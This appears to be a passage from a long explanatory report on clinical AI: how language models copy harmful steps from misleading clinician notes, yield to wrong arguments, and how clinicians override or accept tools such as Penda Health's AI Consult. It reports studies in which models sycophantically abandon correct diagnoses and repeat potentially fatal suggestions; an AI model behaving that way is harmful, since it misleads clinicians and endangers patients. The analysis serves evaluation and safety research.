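The misleading clinician also proposed 259 next steps. A practising clinician graded each by the harm it could do, using a World Health Organization scale. Thirteen were graded harmless, leaving 246 potentially harmful steps. A second clinician graded 114 of the steps and gave the same grade for 78% of them.

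The researchers then counted how many of these steps reappeared in the models' own recommendations. The figures are averages across the 21 variants.

| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Models were better at leaving out the more dangerous suggestions, but nearly a third of the potentially fatal ones still appeared at least once. A doctor who asks only once faces a lower risk than the middle column suggests, because that column counts a step even if it appeared in only one of 20 runs. The count also includes any harmful step that the model would have recommended without her input. The bottom row is based on few examples. The percentages reported for individual models are consistent with a total of 27 potentially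 fatal steps, so one step more or less changes a model's figure by almost four percentage points.

### When the clinician argues

To measure corrigibility and resilience, the team continued the conversations in which the model had seen the expert's notes and listed the correct diagnosis. The team asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis. If the choice was wrong, the simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis with five supporting points that fitted the case. If the choice was right, the clinician argued in the same way for a wrong diagnosis that the journal's experts had found hard to dismiss.

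| Model | Yields when the clinician is right (corrigibility) | Yields when she is wrong (100% minus resilience) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |

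These columns resemble the switching rates in the earlier example of three interfaces, except that here the model is switching in response to the clinician. GPT-4o and Llama gave in whether or not the clinician was right, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. Qwen3-80B Thinking hardly ever changed its answer, so its responses were nearly as uninformative.

GPT-5 shows the trade-off most clearly. More reasoning cut its corrigibility from 86.4% to 26.3% and raised its resilience from 54.3% to 93.8%. The model mostly became harder to persuade, rather than better at telling good arguments from bad, and the difference between how often it yielded to good arguments and to bad ones halved.

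Selection may explain some of this. A model that reasons more makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain are probably on harder cases, where the wrong answer is more plausible. Still, other research suggests something similar. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites a study in which larger models were better at resisting users' false beliefs, although reasoning models could end up justifying them.

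A model's accuracy is also a poor predictor of how it will respond when a user disagrees with it. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* cites tests in which medical vision-language models frequently deferred to the user's opinion over the findings in the image. These errors were only weakly related to the models' size or diagnostic accuracy.

### How often the clinician has to be right

Whether a hospital should prefer a yielding model or a stubborn one depends on how often its clinicians are right when they disagree with the model. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the clinician is right, and suppose the model is right in the rest. If *C* is corrigibility and *R* is resilience, the share of disagreements that end with a correct answer from the model is

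*qC* + (1 − *q*)*R*

The two GPT-5 settings tie when

0.864*q* + 0.543(1 − *q*) = 0.263*q* + 0.938(1 − *q*)

which simplifies to 0.601*q* = 0.395(1 − *q*), so *q* is about 0.40. Above that, GPT-5 does better without reasoning, and below it, with reasoning.

The two AIs in the earlier example of 100 patients fall on opposite sides of this line. With the stronger AI, only the clinician was right in 10 cases and only the AI in 20, so *q* is 0.33. GPT-5 would end up right in 71% of these disagreements with reasoning and 65% without. With the weaker AI, the numbers are reversed and *q* is 0.67. GPT-5 would then end up right in 49% of disagreements with reasoning and 76% without.

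The formula also shows when arguing with the model improves accuracy. The clinician is initially right in a share *q* of disagreements and the model in 1 − *q*. After the argument, GPT-5 without reasoning is right more often than either of them was initially when *q* is between about 0.35 and 0.80. With reasoning, the range is about 0.19 to 0.56. GPT-4o improves on the better of the two initial positions by at most about 1.5 percentage points, so arguing with it has little benefit.

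This illustration is not a forecast. Corrigibility is measured on cases the model first got wrong and resilience on cases it first got right, and these subsets differ between settings. The wrong diagnoses were also unusually plausible. The value of *q* depends on the model, because a better model leaves fewer disagreements in which the clinician is right, and on the question, because she is less likely to be right outside her own field.

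### What makes a model give in

A model should change its answer more readily for a good reason than for a bad one, and to some extent this happens. In 20 of the 21 variants, the model switched to a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than to an implausible one. The exception was Llama, which accepted nearly every wrong diagnosis. But GPT-4o also abandoned a correct answer 78.5% of the time for a diagnosis that an experienced clinician would not have considered.

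When a clinician proposed a wrong diagnosis, adding supporting points had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician included supporting points and in 16.5% when she didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% and 73.9%. The researchers suggest that Sonnet might examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, though they didn't test this. A doctor who has learned how to argue with one model may therefore get the wrong results from another.

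How the clinician is described also affects a model's accuracy. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 308 exam-style questions, each with a clinician's answer, and varied the description of the clinician. Compared with seeing no clinician's answer, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 10.1 points when a domain specialist chose the correct option but fell by 3.2 points when a medical student chose it. Sonnet 5's accuracy likewise rose by 8.8 points with the specialist and fell by 4.2 with the student.

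Explanations mattered more than the speaker's rank. GPT-4o corrected 36.4% of its errors when a specialist gave only an answer, 58.0% when a student gave a valid explanation, and 89.8% when a specialist gave an explanation. But models did not reliably distinguish valid explanations from invented ones. When Zhu and colleagues fabricated plausible support for a wrong option, models abandoned about 30% of their initially correct answers.

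Some of these cues would disadvantage clinicians for no good reason. A correct answer from a physician at a rural community hospital lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.6 points, while the same answer from one at a leading academic centre raised it by 3.2. Sonnet 5 was much less sensitive to the hospital, gaining 3.6 points from the rural physician and 4.2 from the academic one. GPT-4o also followed wrong answers from American physicians slightly more often than from Cameroonian ones (10.9% against 8.4%).

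Deferring to a clinician's track record is easier to defend. Sonnet 5 corrected 18.6% of its errors when the prompt described a physician as right in none of nine previous cases, and 69.5% when it described the physician as right in all nine. The share of correct answers it gave up rose from 1.1% to 11.1%. By the same arithmetic as before, the extra deference improves accuracy if the physician is right in more than about 16% of disagreements, and anyone with such a record should easily exceed that. However, the model saw only a sentence about the record, and anyone can type such a sentence.

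### Remedies

The Stanford and Microsoft researchers tested two changes to the prompt wording, separately and together, on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One added a statement, before the clinician's notes, that she was not confident in her reasoning. The other changed the standing instructions to describe the user as an inexperienced clinician, prone to omissions and errors.

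Both changes largely reversed the harm that misleading notes did to the list of diagnoses. For GPT-5 and Gemini, either change, or both together, closed the gap between working alone and working with misleading notes. Sonnet 4.5 listed the correct diagnosis in 73.0% of runs when the misleading notes came with a statement of uncertainty, slightly more than when it worked alone. Expert notes still helped in every case.

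The changes helped less with the top-ranked diagnosis, the one a busy doctor is most likely to act on. Sonnet 4.5 recovered part of its loss there, while GPT-5 and Gemini recovered little or nothing.

Results for harmful steps were mixed too. The share of moderately harmful steps that the three models repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The share for potentially fatal steps started low and hardly changed, from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 was the hardest to correct. It repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run at baseline, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with the changes, so one of them increased the repetition.

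Telling a model that its user is inexperienced carries a further risk. The researchers tested the new wording only on clinicians' notes, not in arguments, so its effect on corrigibility is unknown. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, two of the three models did worse when a medical student gave them the right answer, which suggests what might go wrong. Stating uncertainty seems better because the doctor can do it herself, and only when she is unsure.

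Another remedy is to run the model many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. This removes most of the harmful steps in the table above, including about five in six of the potentially fatal ones. Ten of the 21 variants had no potentially fatal steps left. GPT-4o still had 29.6% of its potentially fatal steps and Llama had 33.3%, because they repeated the clinician so consistently.

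On average, the filter removed 20.5% of the 214 helpful steps that the expert clinician had proposed. It kept 73.1%, and the models had never repeated the rest. The Gemini models, which copied the fewest harmful steps, kept only 51% to 55% of the helpful ones. The filter also helps less than the table implies, because most doctors ask once, not 20 times. For a doctor who asks once, filtering out a harmful step that appears in 30% of runs removes a 30% risk. But the filter keeps a harmful step that appears in 60% of runs, so the doctor's chance of seeing it rises from 60% to almost certain.

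The team also suggests asking the model before stating one's own view, but warns that copying can still occur when the two opinions are brought together, even in workflows designed to keep them separate.

A clinician's instruction can be harmful even when nobody disputes the diagnosis. In a study published in *Communications Medicine* on 26 September 2026, a team led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, gave 20 open-weight models unsafe clinical instructions and had them choose between harmful and safe actions. Some prompts included a short reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else if it was unsafe. Market Business News reported that the reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% and that 19 of the 20 models improved.

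A reminder takes almost no effort to add, so reducing harmful choices by about two-fifths is worthwhile, but models still make a harmful choice one time in ten. Both rates cover only unsafe instructions, so they don't show whether reminders also make models question sound ones, which would amount to losing corrigibility.

The test produced more than 10 million outputs, but these came from 601 cases, 501 of which were variants of 50 templates. When the researchers repeated the same prompt ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in 80.4% of the groups. In some of the others, the model switched between safe and harmful choices. A hospital that tries an unsafe instruction once and gets a safe answer therefore can't assume the next answer will be safe. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and don't offer it as an estimate of the risk in real care.

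### Whether a model that yields is under control

Controllability means changing a model's output in the intended direction and no further. A clinician who disputes a diagnosis intends to reach the right one, and she doesn't control that outcome if the model accepts her wrong diagnoses as readily as her right ones. Llama was the most controllable of these models by a different standard, since a clinician could move it to almost any diagnosis.

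A model should yield when the clinician has information that the model can't get. If she reports that the child's eardrum is bulging, the model has no basis for disputing it and should revise its advice. It should also defer to her on the tone of a letter or a patient's stated wishes. The arguments in the Stanford and Microsoft test relied on information already in the case, so the test measured whether a model changes its interpretation of the same facts. The clinician's assertion alone is a much weaker reason for that kind of change.

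For questions of interpretation, resilience arguably deserves more weight than the break-even formula gives it. A doctor can still override a model that wrongly keeps its answer and prescribe what she thinks best, but a model that wrongly switches to her answer removes the one objection that might have stopped her, and may leave her more confident than before. On that view, GPT-5 with reasoning could be the safer choice even when *q* is somewhat above 0.40.

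The case for the more yielding model is that wrong objections take time to answer, and a doctor who hears the same confident objection three times may abandon a correct decision. In Choudhury and colleagues' pilot study, nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw, even though the model didn't argue for them. The experiments in which simulated clinicians argued with the models can't show how much persistence would add to that, because no real clinician had to decide what to do next.

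## Overriding advice in live care

A clinician overrides a model when she sees its advice and decides otherwise. She can do this even when she can't change the advice. Different ways of overriding leave different traces in the medical record.

A clinician can dismiss an alert with one click. The record then shows that she continued despite the warning, but often not why. Edits to a model's draft are harder to count as overrides. She might keep nine sentences of a treatment plan and delete only the tenth, but that sentence may have recommended an antibiotic. Some software also prepares a prescription or test order for her to sign, which she can refuse by cancelling it.

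A clinician can override a tool's advice only after seeing it. If a hospital reports that doctors "did not follow" a tool in 40% of visits, they may have read the advice and disagreed, or they may never have opened the tool.

Clinicians have a formal right to override nearly every clinical product, but to exercise that right they must see the advice in time, know enough to judge it, and be free to act on their own judgement without much extra work or trouble with their employer. A doctor working outside her field with a full waiting room is much less able to use the right well than a specialist with an hour to spare.

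### What override rates show

Researchers have counted overrides for decades, mostly of rule-based drug alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found a similar range, 46.2% to 96.2%.

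Later figures are near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that physicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of more than 4.4 million alerts. The software in those two hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, so it seems unlikely that clinicians read them all.

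A high override rate can mean that the alerts are bad or that doctors are wrong to override them. Suppose doctors at two hospitals each see 100 alerts and override 90. At the first hospital, only ten alerts mattered, and the doctors acted on exactly those ten. At the second, 60 alerts mattered and the doctors acted on ten of them, so 50 of their 90 overrides were mistakes. The first hospital needs fewer alerts, while the second needs its doctors to take alerts more seriously. The two problems are connected, since frequent false alarms lead doctors to ignore alerts.

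Telling the two apart requires reviewing the overrides. Poly and colleagues tabulate studies that did so, and the results vary widely. For alerts about drug interactions, reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in one study and 84% appropriate in another. For alerts about kidney function, the share was 12% in one study and 87.5% in another. Allergy alerts look more clearly at fault, because in every study that reported them separately, reviewers judged at least 83% of the overrides appropriate. But in the Saudi hospitals, allergy alerts were among those that clinicians most often overrode wrongly.

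Even the clinicians who override alerts most are often right to do so. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied US primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant drug interaction alerts. Clinicians still overrode 60% of the rest. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% of these overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

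The reasons clinicians give for overrides are only partly informative. "Will monitor" is one of the most common, but it justifies an override only if someone then monitors the patient. In the Saudi hospitals, clinicians recorded no reason for 37.7% of overrides.

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found it problematic for hospitals to switch off the alerts that clinicians override most, because physicians differ in what they know about drugs and departments differ in how routinely they monitor patients. For example, a warning that a kidney specialist doesn't need may be the only protection for a patient on a surgical ward.

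### How AI Consult works

A language model can process the clinician's notes to determine whether to interrupt, which a simple rule can't do. Penda Health, a network of 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, uses one this way. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult.

Penda's error-checking tool, AI Consult, began in February 2024 as a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians clicked it during a visit and chose what they wanted feedback on. Penda's staff audited 100 responses, rated 85 of them better than neutral and found none harmful. But clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits, and often didn't act on correct advice when they did. *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes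 the limited uptake to the design, because clinicians had to interrupt the consultation to ask for help.

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever a clinician fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves on, the software removes the patient's identity and sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of Kenyan guidelines, information about Penda's clinics, and examples of when to return each of three colours. Green shows a tick on the screen. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

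She has to acknowledge a red flag, but she can close the pop-up without reading the advice or changing her plan. In one published example, a clinician had prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The pop-up showed a warning that there was no sign of the kind of infection metronidazole treats. The clinician removed the drug and kept the rehydration salts.

Penda set the thresholds for each colour mainly by rewording the prompt and changing its examples. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because a clinician can't choose tests or reach a diagnosis safely without them. An early version also turned red when parts of the patient's history were missing. Those alerts were reasonable, but Penda's clinicians would have had to write much longer notes than usual to satisfy them, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Its clinics don't routinely take children's blood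 pressure, so Penda also stopped the tool from flagging those readings as missing.

Timing mattered as much as the thresholds. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. She could still accept the advice, but it came too late to be much use. Speed mattered for the same reason, and Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it responded faster than reasoning models.

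### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the flags it would have shown. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579. Their paper probably swaps two digits in the size of the group with the tool, which it gives as 20,589 and OpenAI's account gives as 20,859.

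A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. After a month's induction, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study's other figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

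OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and selected the physicians, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. Random allocation and blinded rating offer some protection against bias, but they don't correct for differences in documentation, which is a more basic problem. The physicians judged only what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement was a 32% reduction in history-taking errors, where a clinician may have asked the right question but not recorded the answer. Fuller notes don't explain the fall in treatment errors as easily, because prescribing the wrong drug is an error however much the clinician writes.

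Patients didn't clearly benefit from AI Consult. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. But all 36 clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it improved their care, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial.

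The study is most informative about why clinicians override. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the last check of some part of the record still returned a red flag. At first this was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the flags, so the pop-ups changed little. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told each how their rate ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest.

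Over the same period, the tool's reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to the 13% in the main result. Coaching probably explains much of the increase, though perhaps not all, because Penda also made the software faster and revised the prompt during the first month.

Ranking clinicians this way counts every override as a failure, even when the clinician was right to override. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red flag on treatment, compared with 34% of visits that ended green. The flags are therefore informative, but in nearly a third of the red-flag visits the physicians found no treatment error. Penda left clinicians' formal right to override unchanged, but the ranking made overriding less comfortable and gave clinicians who wanted a better rank a reason to give in to mistaken flags.

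In some apparent overrides, the clinician may never have seen the advice. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending that the clinician recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. At the time, the pop-ups didn't always appear and Penda didn't yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician rejected the advice or never saw it.

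### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial that tested whether patients do better when clinicians use AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research.

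The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Physicians decided which events counted without knowing which patients' clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The tool may have cut the odds of failure by as much as 45% or raised them by as much as 8%. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to one more.

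The trial could have missed an effect of AI Consult on patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and it could not reliably detect a reduction of a quarter. Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician prescribes, so better decisions can do little to improve outcomes within two weeks.

The written records did improve with the tool. Physicians rated 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high when clinicians had the tool. But the software lets clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may sometimes have been rating text written by GPT-4o.

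Specific decisions changed less. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics, the treatment of high blood pressure or the diagnosis of malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents. Clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics rather than prescribing fewer.

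### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.08, yet the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. Both can be correct if the two groups of patients attended different clinics. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by a quarter at each of two clinics:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
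|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 16 of 1,600 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| High-risk clinic | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 48 of 1,600 (3.0%) |
| Both together | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) | 51 of 2,000 (2.55%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of the patients whose clinicians had access to it were at the high-risk clinic. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

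Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal in their results, but the uneven spread of patients across clinics suggests a similar cause. They randomised clinical officers rather than patients, and some officers saw more patients than others. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the comparison group, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison would be biased against the tool. A few officers in the AI group with many difficult patients could have the same effect.

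The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still compatible with no benefit. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, but this is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### Good and bad overrides among 1,000 red alerts

The trial also provides rare data on individual overrides. A panel of six experienced Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the safety and appropriateness of the model's advice, recorded whether the clinician followed it, and judged whether that decision was justified. The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

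It would be easy to conclude that clinicians wrongly overrode the tool seven times out of ten, but the counts in the trial's flow diagram show otherwise:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or unsafe | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All advice | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
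| Clinician's decision justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

The panel called 716 decisions unjustified. In most of these (487), the clinician had followed part of the advice. Clinicians had rejected the advice outright in only 214.

The rejections themselves still look poor. Clinicians rejected safe advice 206 times and unsafe advice 17 times, and the panel considered only 18 of all 232 rejections justified. The diagram doesn't show which 18, but even if all of them were rejections of safe advice, the panel would still have faulted 188 of those 206, or about nine in ten. Reviewers of rule-based alerts have usually judged a much larger share of overrides justified.

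Clinicians were somewhat selective, rejecting 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice. The 40% figure is based on only 42 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 56%. Clinicians fully or partly followed the other 25 pieces of unsafe advice, and the diagram doesn't show whether those who followed only part of the advice left out the dangerous part.

If clinicians had followed every red alert in full, they would have acted on all 918 pieces of safe advice instead of 712, and on all 42 unsafe pieces instead of 25. On the panel's ratings, Penda's efforts to raise acceptance seem fairly justified, at least while the model is this accurate. But as with interface B in the earlier worked example, persuasion helps only as long as the AI is better than the clinician. Penda built AI Consult to make it easy to switch models, and clinicians trained to clear red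 flags would probably keep clearing them if the new model were worse.

### What the panel may not have seen

The panel judged each decision afterwards, with time to think and the model's advice in front of them. Clinical officers had only minutes to decide, and a patient might be unable to pay for a test or unwilling to take another drug. If an officer overrode the advice for such a reason but didn't record it, a sensible decision would look careless to the panel.

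Clinicians in the 2025 study described such problems. One said that AI Consult flagged injections red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. Others asked for advice that reflected locally available drugs and Kenyan guidelines on particular conditions, although the prompt already summarised Kenyan guidance. Some usually completed the record after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so they had little chance to act on a warning.

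Partial acceptance is especially hard to judge from a record because one alert can contain several recommendations. In another of Penda's examples, a clinician received a red flag about anaemia in a two-year-old's blood test. It recommended adding anaemia to the diagnosis, considering further tests and asking about diet. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, but the final record shows no new tests. Depending on how strict they were, reviewers might call this incomplete or say that the clinician followed the important part and left out tests that would hardly have changed the treatment.

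The panel may also have been biased towards the model. Reading a fluent argument for a plan before judging a clinician who departed from it could make the departure look worse, much as the model's advice might sway a clinician. In the table, the panel judged that 180 of the decisions to follow advice in full were justified, exactly the number in which it had rated the advice safe. That may be a coincidence or simply good sense, but it suggests that the panel's verdict on the clinician depended heavily on its verdict on the advice.

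Other reviewers might also have judged the treatments differently. Physicians who rated the same visit in the 2025 study agreed only modestly on whether the treatment was wrong (kappa 0.22). In the drug-alert studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, agreement on whether an override was appropriate ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. Judging a whole treatment plan leaves much more room for opinion than checking a dose limit against a published rule.

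Unrecorded constraints are unlikely to explain nearly all 214 rejections, especially since clinicians had ignored so many red flags before the coaching began. But the panel's figure is probably an upper limit on the number of bad overrides. Penda could narrow the uncertainty by letting clinicians tap a reason such as "patient declined" or "drug not in stock" when they close a red flag, and by asking reviewers to write their own plan for each patient before they see the model's.

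## Whether clinicians tell wrong advice from right

The Kenyan panel had to work out afterwards which overrides were mistakes. Experiments avoid that problem and can measure separately how often clinicians dismiss good advice and how often they accept bad advice.

### Good advice that goes unused

An early trial suggested that doctors gained little from using language models in diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who didn't know which physicians had GPT-4 scored each answer on its possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

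The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

The trial compared total scores, not how doctors responded to individual pieces of advice, so it doesn't show that they ignored better advice from GPT-4. GPT-4's solo score came from a prompt that the researchers had refined and that included the whole case. A physician who asked a narrow question may never have received the good answer. The scoring also rewarded thorough lists of findings, so a physician could agree with everything GPT-4 wrote but lose points for typing out only half of it. The solo score comes from three runs of six cases, which is why the interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians without it was so wide (2 to 30 points).

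Later results are better. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a second randomised trial, in which physicians with access to a chatbot made better patient-care decisions than those without it, and spent more time on each case. Work cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that the benefit may be larger when doctors have had training in AI or when the model is part of a planned diagnostic process. Access to a good model is not enough to ensure that doctors use its advice well.

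*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* measured clinicians' rejection of AI advice more directly, although it tested an image classifier rather than a language model. Clinicians diagnosed an ear image, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final one. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and 379 of the switches were correct. They rejected the AI's diagnosis in the other 104, and 71 of those final diagnoses were wrong.

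These counts are enough to estimate the two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. When clinicians were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer at least 84% of the time (379 of at most 450 cases). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer about 70% of the time (between 28 of 41 and 33 of 46). They were therefore selective, much like the clinicians using interface C in the earlier worked example.

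The clinicians' rejections look poor mainly because the AI was right in at least three-quarters of the disagreements. If the AI had been less accurate, rejecting its advice as often might have looked like good judgement. The advice also did not cause every change of mind. The AI had agreed with 33 of the 46 correct diagnoses that clinicians abandoned.

### Wrong advice that gets accepted

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it against other evidence. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed this in 27 radiologists, who read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20%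 when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, from 82% to 46%.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews this experiment among others and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with design limits. This experiment's design is limited because no radiologist read the mammograms without a suggestion. The fall from 80% to 20% therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

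The main trial with a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

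The researchers planted errors in the recommendations that 22 physicians received for three of the six cases. The other 22 physicians received recommendations without planted errors. MedPath, which reproduces the trial's registry entry, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
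|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they scored 2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7% on the flawed ones, about 23 points lower. The same calculation for ranking the correct diagnosis first also gives 61.7%, so physicians apparently still reached the right diagnosis in about six in ten flawed cases.

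Some of them may have done so without seeing the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 23 points.

The trial compared flawed AI advice with error-free AI advice. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was better or worse than none. It also doesn't show that the training failed, because every participant had taken it and untrained physicians might have done worse. The same research group has since tested a nudge intended to make doctors check more carefully.

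Physicians also seldom detected harmful AI advice in a 2026 preprint with 225 participants, according to Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*

### A bias towards machines, or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply that the trial's result was the ordinary effect of wrong information on reasoning, not a bias specific to machines. A mislabelled blood test or a confident but mistaken colleague might have lowered the scores just as much.

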